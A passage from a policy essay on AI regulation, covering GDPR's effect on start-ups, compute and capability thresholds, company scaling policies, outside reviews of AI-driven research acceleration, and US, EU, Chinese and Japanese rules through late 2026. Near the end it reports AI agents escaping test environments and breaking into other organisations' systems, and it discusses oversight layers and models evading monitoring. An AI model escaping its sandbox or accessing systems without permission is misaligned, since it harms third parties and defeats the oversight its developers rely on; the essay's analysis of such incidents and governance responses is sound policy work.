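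The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reported 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, based on an early version of the study. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* gave a relative drop of 36% for the published version. Anything else that favoured American start-ups from mid-2018 would also look like an effect of the law. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors in particular made fewer European deals and partly compensated by investing alongside European partners.

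The effect on mobile apps seems to have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers cannot tell in advance which will succeed. The number of new apps that became popular fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the value of apps to consumers would eventually be about a third lower, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

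The study has no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so it affected almost every app, and the estimates rest mainly on changes over time. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements. The survey supports the direction of the result but cannot confirm effects as large as a third or a half.

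The app industry was about ten years old in 2018 and included some of the world's richest companies. The newest companies suffered most, but they were entering an established field. Like Rogers's results on inexperienced firms, this finding supports making compliance easier for small companies at any stage of a technology's development, but it does not show that an entire young industry needs lighter rules.

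The effect of the EU's AI Act on investment is hard to measure by comparing European companies with foreign ones, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. The Commission's early plan to revise the Act adds to the difficulty, since investors may have been reacting to the rules they expected instead of those in the Act.

### Stricter rules for new products than for old ones

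Strict early rules that apply only to new products can keep more dangerous old ones in use. In 1983 the lawyer Peter Huber noted that regulators screen new products before sale but usually have to prove that an existing product is dangerous before they can remove it. The economist Robert Stavins later analysed the same double standard in environmental law, where tough limits on new power plants gave owners a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running. Courts may also favour older products. Galasso and Luo cite a 1999 experiment in which judges preferred an old product with known hazards to a new one with uncertain risks, even when the new one was safer on average.

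Suppose an existing device seriously injures 10 of every 100,000 patients, and a new one would injure 4. If 500,000 patients a year would switch, each year of delay for review leads to 30 avoidable injuries. But suppose a quarter of such new devices injure 40 in 100,000, while the rest injure 4. The average for new devices is then 13, and releasing them all without review would cause 15 more injuries a year than keeping the old one. The double standard is a mistake in the first case and a sensible precaution in the second, so a regulator needs some idea of how often new products are more dangerous than the ones they replace.

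A duty to test each new AI model could encourage a developer to keep an older, less secure model in service. A regulator could reduce this problem by offering a quick review for a replacement that does the same work and performs better on safety tests. This reasoning does not apply to a model with dangerous new abilities, because it would add risks that no older product has.

### Why rare catastrophes are missing

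All these studies measure things that happen often, such as patents, investments and injuries to individual patients. Even deaths were almost too rare for Rogers to study. The device types he examined had on average one reported death every five years before their move to Class I, and he describes the fall in deaths as only suggestive. Grennan and Town note that rare events such as recalls are poor evidence of how well a product normally performs. It is also hard to judge a product's rarest failures from its normal performance.

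Suppose a strict rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A study would need about 47,000 years of data with the rule, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Observing twelve device types for 20 years provides 240 years of data. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule prevents an expected $500 million in losses a year. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to a lower class brings about $53 million a year in innovation benefits. Researchers could measure the innovation benefits fairly well, miss the safety benefit entirely, and conclude that the rule should be repealed.

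Aviation regulators have the same problem with their limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a new airliner for that long before selling it. Instead, engineers test the parts, estimate how often each fails and calculate the chance that several will fail together. AI developers can't yet do this, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates.

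## Rules designed to change: thresholds, triggers and expiry dates

Legislators who cannot measure a rare risk can write a law that adjusts as evidence comes in. A duty can apply only above a threshold, start when a stated event happens, or end on a set date. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany recommends passing such laws now, with few duties in force at first, so that developers know which duties each advance in capability will trigger. Several companies have written similar triggers into their safety policies, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached one.

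### Fixed compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Developers of such models have extra duties. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Federal officials used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order and a 2025 export rule, both since withdrawn, and two senators proposed it again in a 2025 bill. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number in the executive order arbitrary.

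A fixed number drifts in both of the ways that Dickinson and Frazier describe. Suppose four developers each quadruple their training computation every year, while better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third. The law applies above 10^25 FLOP, and the table shows each developer's largest model in units of 10^25:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
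| Developer A | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Developer B | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Developer C | 0.13 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Developer D | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Developers the law covers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Computation needed to match A's first model | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

By year 2 the law covers three developers instead of one, although nobody voted to extend it. But developer D is exempt that year, even though its model is more capable than the one that brought developer A under the law in year 0.

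Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the first effect. Their median estimate of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 rises from 7 to 81. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 for models above 10^25 in 2028. They also fitted the forecast to data from before 2024, and some of the models will never be on sale in Europe. But the upward trend is hard to doubt. In March 2025 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^26 as above the frontier, and a month later Kumar and Manning reported estimates that two public models had exceeded it. Spending on computation has kept growing since, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though these figures cover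 running models as well as training them.

Governments can correct the drift if they have the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can do so without a new Act, and can also place duties on a model below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Regulators also depend on developers to report how much computation they used, since most companies do not publish the figure and outsiders can only estimate it.

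### Other ways to choose who is covered

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest one so far. In the example, this rule would apply to A and B every year. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within that range until 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay stable. But the rule would stop covering models with a given capability once the largest model had used more than ten times their computation, however dangerous that capability remained. A developer's duties would also depend on how much computation its rivals had used, which it might not know.

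A capability threshold applies to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever it cost to train. It fits the reason for the duty more closely than a computation threshold does, but a developer can test for the capability only after at least partly training the model, and good tests are hard to build. Computation is known in advance and easy to count, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using it as an initial filter. Developers would have to test models above a computation threshold, and any further duties would depend on the results.

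Revenue is easier still to check. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups. However, investors can pay for a frontier model long before the company sells anything, and revenue doesn't measure what a model can do.

Legislators could also regulate a company as a whole once it spends a certain amount on AI research. This approach suits duties that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting whistleblowers, securing weights and controlling how staff use unreleased models. A spending threshold would miss a small company that cheaply copied a leading model by training on its answers.

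### How quickly a capability spreads

A capability threshold keeps the same meaning over time, but the duty attached to it protects people less as the capability spreads. For example, a law that requires developers to block requests for help with hacking does little to stop criminals once they can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

The cost of using a given capability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of test performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The rate also varies with the task. Another study cited there found that the price fell 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

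The best downloadable models are months behind the best closed models, though the gap depends on the measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that it had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6–7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests.

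Models behind the frontier can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. American or European duties on the developers of closed models would not have prevented this.

A duty on frontier developers may therefore provide only about half a year before a hacking ability is free to download. Pilz and colleagues advise preparing early for dangerous capabilities, which suggests how to use that time. A developer whose tests reveal a new ability would promptly tell the government and give defenders access to the model, so that they could find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit before its wider release. Anthropic's policy includes a modest version of this for biology. If a model can replace the rare experts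 needed to design new weapons, the company will identify the most worrying methods and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

Six months is long enough to repair a browser many times but too short to replace old hospital equipment or build up a stock of vaccines. For those hazards, legislators would need to slow the spread of AI capabilities, for instance by restricting the publication of weights. That works only if other countries with capable developers do the same.

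### Capability triggers in company frameworks

Before any law required it, the largest developers promised to tighten their safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place.

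OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and also during development for models with Critical capability, which could open new routes. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm if nobody took precautions. It tests models regularly to get a warning before they reach one.

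Both companies made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some of its measures would protect society only if the whole field adopted them. A company that keeps its promise alone loses customers and may prevent little harm, so it has good reason to break the promise when the trigger is reached. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this time-consistency problem.

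### What happened as the triggers approached

Anthropic's policy has the fullest public history. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied that standard for the first time. The company tightened its safeguards as promised, but to a standard it had just made easier to meet.

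A trigger does little good if nobody checks afterwards that the safeguard works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

By February 2026 another trigger was close. At the time, Anthropic's policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and drops the commitment to pause.

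Anthropic's reason was that a developer that stopped alone would let the least careful rivals set the pace. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's promises were worth much.

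The reasoning about rivals is sound, though incomplete, and some formal models of competition reach a similar result. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The main change was that keeping it now meant giving up more.

### The AI-research threshold

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate.

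Outside reviewers found it hard to confirm Anthropic's reports on this threshold. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the report used as part of its evidence.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same report that it had passed a factor of 2. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

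METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

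These numbers cannot show whether progress has passed a line at exactly 2. If a law used such a line, the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the method that gave 1.97. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting an outside body measure progress and by applying the duty whenever a developer cannot rule out that it has crossed the line. Anthropic followed the second principle with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

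On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document dated one day earlier, the company did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on what Anthropic expected from future models. American law penalises companies that mislead investors, which may have encouraged caution in a way that a voluntary policy does not.

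METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the announcement came about four months late.

The terms of METR's reviews limit what the public can learn from them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the risk that the models might act against their developer's wishes. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. A legislature could require the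 developer to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence.

### Whether a promise to tighten is kept

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for that stage is to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of AI development, check its models' behaviour systematically and produce reports with outside review. Some of this was under way, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal on testing its own safeguards in early October, almost three months early.

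The company then went further than its policy required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

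A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does little about the danger the AI-research threshold is meant to address, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside companies and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

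Anthropic has tightened its safeguards when it reached a trigger, withdrawn a promise to pause before having to keep it, and later held back models without having promised to. Someone who had read only the policy would have predicted these decisions poorly. The company also wrote the policy, measured its own compliance and could change the terms within weeks. Skladany objects that such pledges carry no penalties and do not bind every developer. The pledges have still helped legislators, who can now see which triggers are hard to measure and which safeguards companies can deliver.

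### Expiry dates, delayed starts and reviews

A rule that changes or expires on a set date requires no measurement. Setting the date also lets legislators decide in advance what will happen if their successors do nothing, which matters because blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one.

| Clause | If the legislature does nothing | Who needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause on a duty | The duty ends | Those who want to keep the duty |
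| Sunset clause on an exemption | The exempted duty can begin | The exempt industry |
| Delayed start | The duty begins | Those who oppose the duty |
| Mandatory review | Nothing changes | Anyone who wants a change |

The FDA's practice of putting unfamiliar devices in its strictest class creates a similar default without a date.

A sunset clause is a weak check on an exemption if the industry that benefits is well organised, as the seven extensions of spaceflight's learning period suggest. Duties with an expiry date can lapse more easily. In July 2023 the federal programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorists lapsed, although nobody had shown that its rules were unnecessary. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The federal ban on selling certain semi-automatic weapons ended more deliberately in 2004,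 when its ten-year term ran out and Congress chose not to renew it.

Scholars disagree about whether temporary laws improve decisions. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that they help legislators who face a new problem with little information, because evidence can build up before the next vote. Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, criticizes expiring tax provisions because they can disguise the long-term cost of a tax cut and because each renewal gives legislators another chance to seek contributions from the people who benefit.

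American states have also tried sunset clauses on whole agencies. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, reports that 36 states adopted them, mostly in the late 1970s, and that about a third later repealed or suspended them. Reviewing every agency took a lot of legislators' time, and they abolished few important ones. Taxes and state agencies differ greatly from AI safety, but repeated reviews would take similar effort, and an AI regulator would need technical staff to produce evidence worth voting on.

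A delayed start gives companies time to prepare and means that obligations tighten unless someone intervenes. It also gives opponents time to organise before anyone has benefited from the duty. The European Union's decision to reopen the AI Act before all of it applied shows how vulnerable such a clause can be. Mandatory reviews are the easiest to pass and the easiest to ignore, because they don't commit anyone to changing the rules.

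None of these clauses keeps a compute threshold up to date. If training computation grows fourfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, so a threshold would be obsolete long before a typical sunset date. A legislature could make the threshold expire but keep the safety duty permanent. For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might lapse after 18 months unless the regulator confirmed or replaced it. If it lapsed, every developer above a certain research budget would have to test its models until the regulator acted. Large developers would then want the regulator to act on time, though smaller rivals might prefer a delay if the budget rule exempted them.

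## What has happened to AI developers' obligations since 2023

At the start of 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law that placed safety duties specifically on frontier developers. By December 2026, California and the European Union both have one, and New York's takes effect within weeks. The US government also reviews some models before release, under an arrangement it calls voluntary. Duties on the most capable models have risen overall, although the United States dropped its only federal reporting duty in 2025. The European Commission also moved to postpone duties on more ordinary uses of AI.

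### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden created the federal reporting duty by executive order in October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not give officials the power to stop a training run or a release.

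President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised this during his campaign, and no new evidence about AI safety prompted it. That July, his AI Action Plan called for removing more regulations and for considering a state's approach to AI when awarding federal money, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies.

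### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

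SB 53 lets each company write its own plan and does not require anyone's approval. The main change is that a company can no longer ignore a plan it has published. It can still weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with this part of the law.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million, and brought most of the other duties close to California's. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

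### Attempts to stop the states

The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025) that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 stayed in force.

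A more serious challenge came from Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

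In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The plans had to cover how developers protect unpublished weights, respond to incidents and manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day.

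Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. But Roll Call found that the bill drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. A developer in California would have faced many similar duties and much higher possible fines. States would have lost the power to demand anything more for three years, and judging by other temporary exemptions, the industry would probably have asked for an extension.

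### What the White House asks before release

Two days before that draft appeared, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on frontier models. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but also sets up a procedure for officials to examine models before the public can use them.

President Trump's executive order on AI gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models, according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White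 House had postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly does not authorize a licensing or preclearance requirement.

On paper, the White House asks developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day security review, and they may refuse. In practice, the government has been stricter. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By July the administration was choosing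 which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) calls this a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

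Companies have reasons to cooperate with a request they could legally refuse. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that eight AI companies agreed in May to supply the Department of War's classified networks, and suppliers have an interest in staying on good terms with their customers.

The exact terms of the review are not public. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but several leading developers had not seen it on the day officials were due to brief them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the system as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covers.

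### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

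1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Each company has promised to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for the controls and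 aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

These deadlines are in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The companies also choose their own auditors, much as Boeing chose the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. It will be clear in December whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be much harder to verify whether those auditors can see enough to find a problem.

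### Three bills in Congress

Meanwhile, senators had been trying to write a law. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that their committee would not act before the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, proposed federal standards, continuous testing, independent audits and mandatory incident reports, but without any legislative text (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

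Stronger bills followed the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones as they stood on 4 December:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, House | Schiff, Senate | Trahan, House |
| Status | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Introduced, no Republican backer | Revised bill, no Republican backer |
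| Approval required before every covered release | No | Yes | No |
| Government can block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Only the MONITOR Act would license models in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act would still regulate more of a developer's work, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research, powers that Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

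Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it passed, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the computation used to train the largest models keeps growing fourfold a year, it would increase eightfold in those 18 months. But the evaluators need time to hire staff and build tests, so a shorter delay might produce worse tests.

None of the three bills is law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues say Democrats are about to take control, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

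### Europe

The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must document its model, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

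For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion of turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

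The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies reported that AI agents had escaped tests. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe's strictest AI duties begin too late to address a danger that arises before release.

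The Commission has been more lenient about less powerful systems. In November 2025 it proposed to postpone duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Duties on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, could start as late as August 2028. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also proposed to drop the general duty on companies to train their staff in AI and to extend the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The plan did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, so European rules were tightening for the most advanced models while they loosened for familiar uses.

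### China and Japan

China's obligations were strict from the start. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These rules are at least as much about political control of content as about accidents or misuse. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

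Japan chose the lightest approach of any large economy with an AI law. Its act of May 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it imposes no fines. Japan has few frontier developers, so its government had more to gain from encouraging companies to adopt AI than from restricting the ones that build it.

### What moved the rules

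Unlike the American drug laws, most of the AI rules came before any disaster, so something else must explain their timing.

Elections explain the repeal of Biden's order, since it came before anyone could have learned much from the order. Growing capability better explains the reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had given only a few partners access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the classified tests in Trump's order measure this kind of ability. The order also came before the best-known accidents, which happened in the summer.

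An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed a similar incident a few days later, and members of Congress called for a government-controlled "kill switch", according to SiliconANGLE. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

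These incidents changed what lawmakers asked for. The September accord mentions models that hack other systems, and Cantwell's proposal mentions agents "escaping secure testing environments". The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, where such dangers first appear. None of these subjects was prominent in Biden's order.

It is harder to say why the December bills are so much stronger than the June draft. Both the incidents and an election happened in between. Hashim and colleagues also report a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Trahan's revised bill dropped the June draft's preemption of state laws on AI development. She had faced strong criticism over preemption before the draft appeared, so political pressure alone might have changed her mind.

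### Little evidence on compliance

Researchers have no comparison group for these laws because the leading developers sell in both California and Europe. A developer that publishes better safety reports in 2026 may be obeying SB 53, preparing for a European inspection, reassuring investors or responding to its own accidents.

The laws are also new. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the Commission gained the power to fine developers four months ago, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report, which will be the first regular count under an American law.

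Even that count will miss some important events. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. If reports increase, it will be unclear whether models have become more dangerous or companies are reporting incidents more honestly.

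### Who wants what

AI companies mostly say they want rules, but they disagree about which ones. Some in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation once Trump's vetting began, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A published reporting duty is easier to plan for than a request that may arrive days before a launch. In December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards that would keep people in control of advanced AI, while Anthropic's Amodei wants a law that places outside evaluators at AI companies.

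They differ more sharply in their political spending. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

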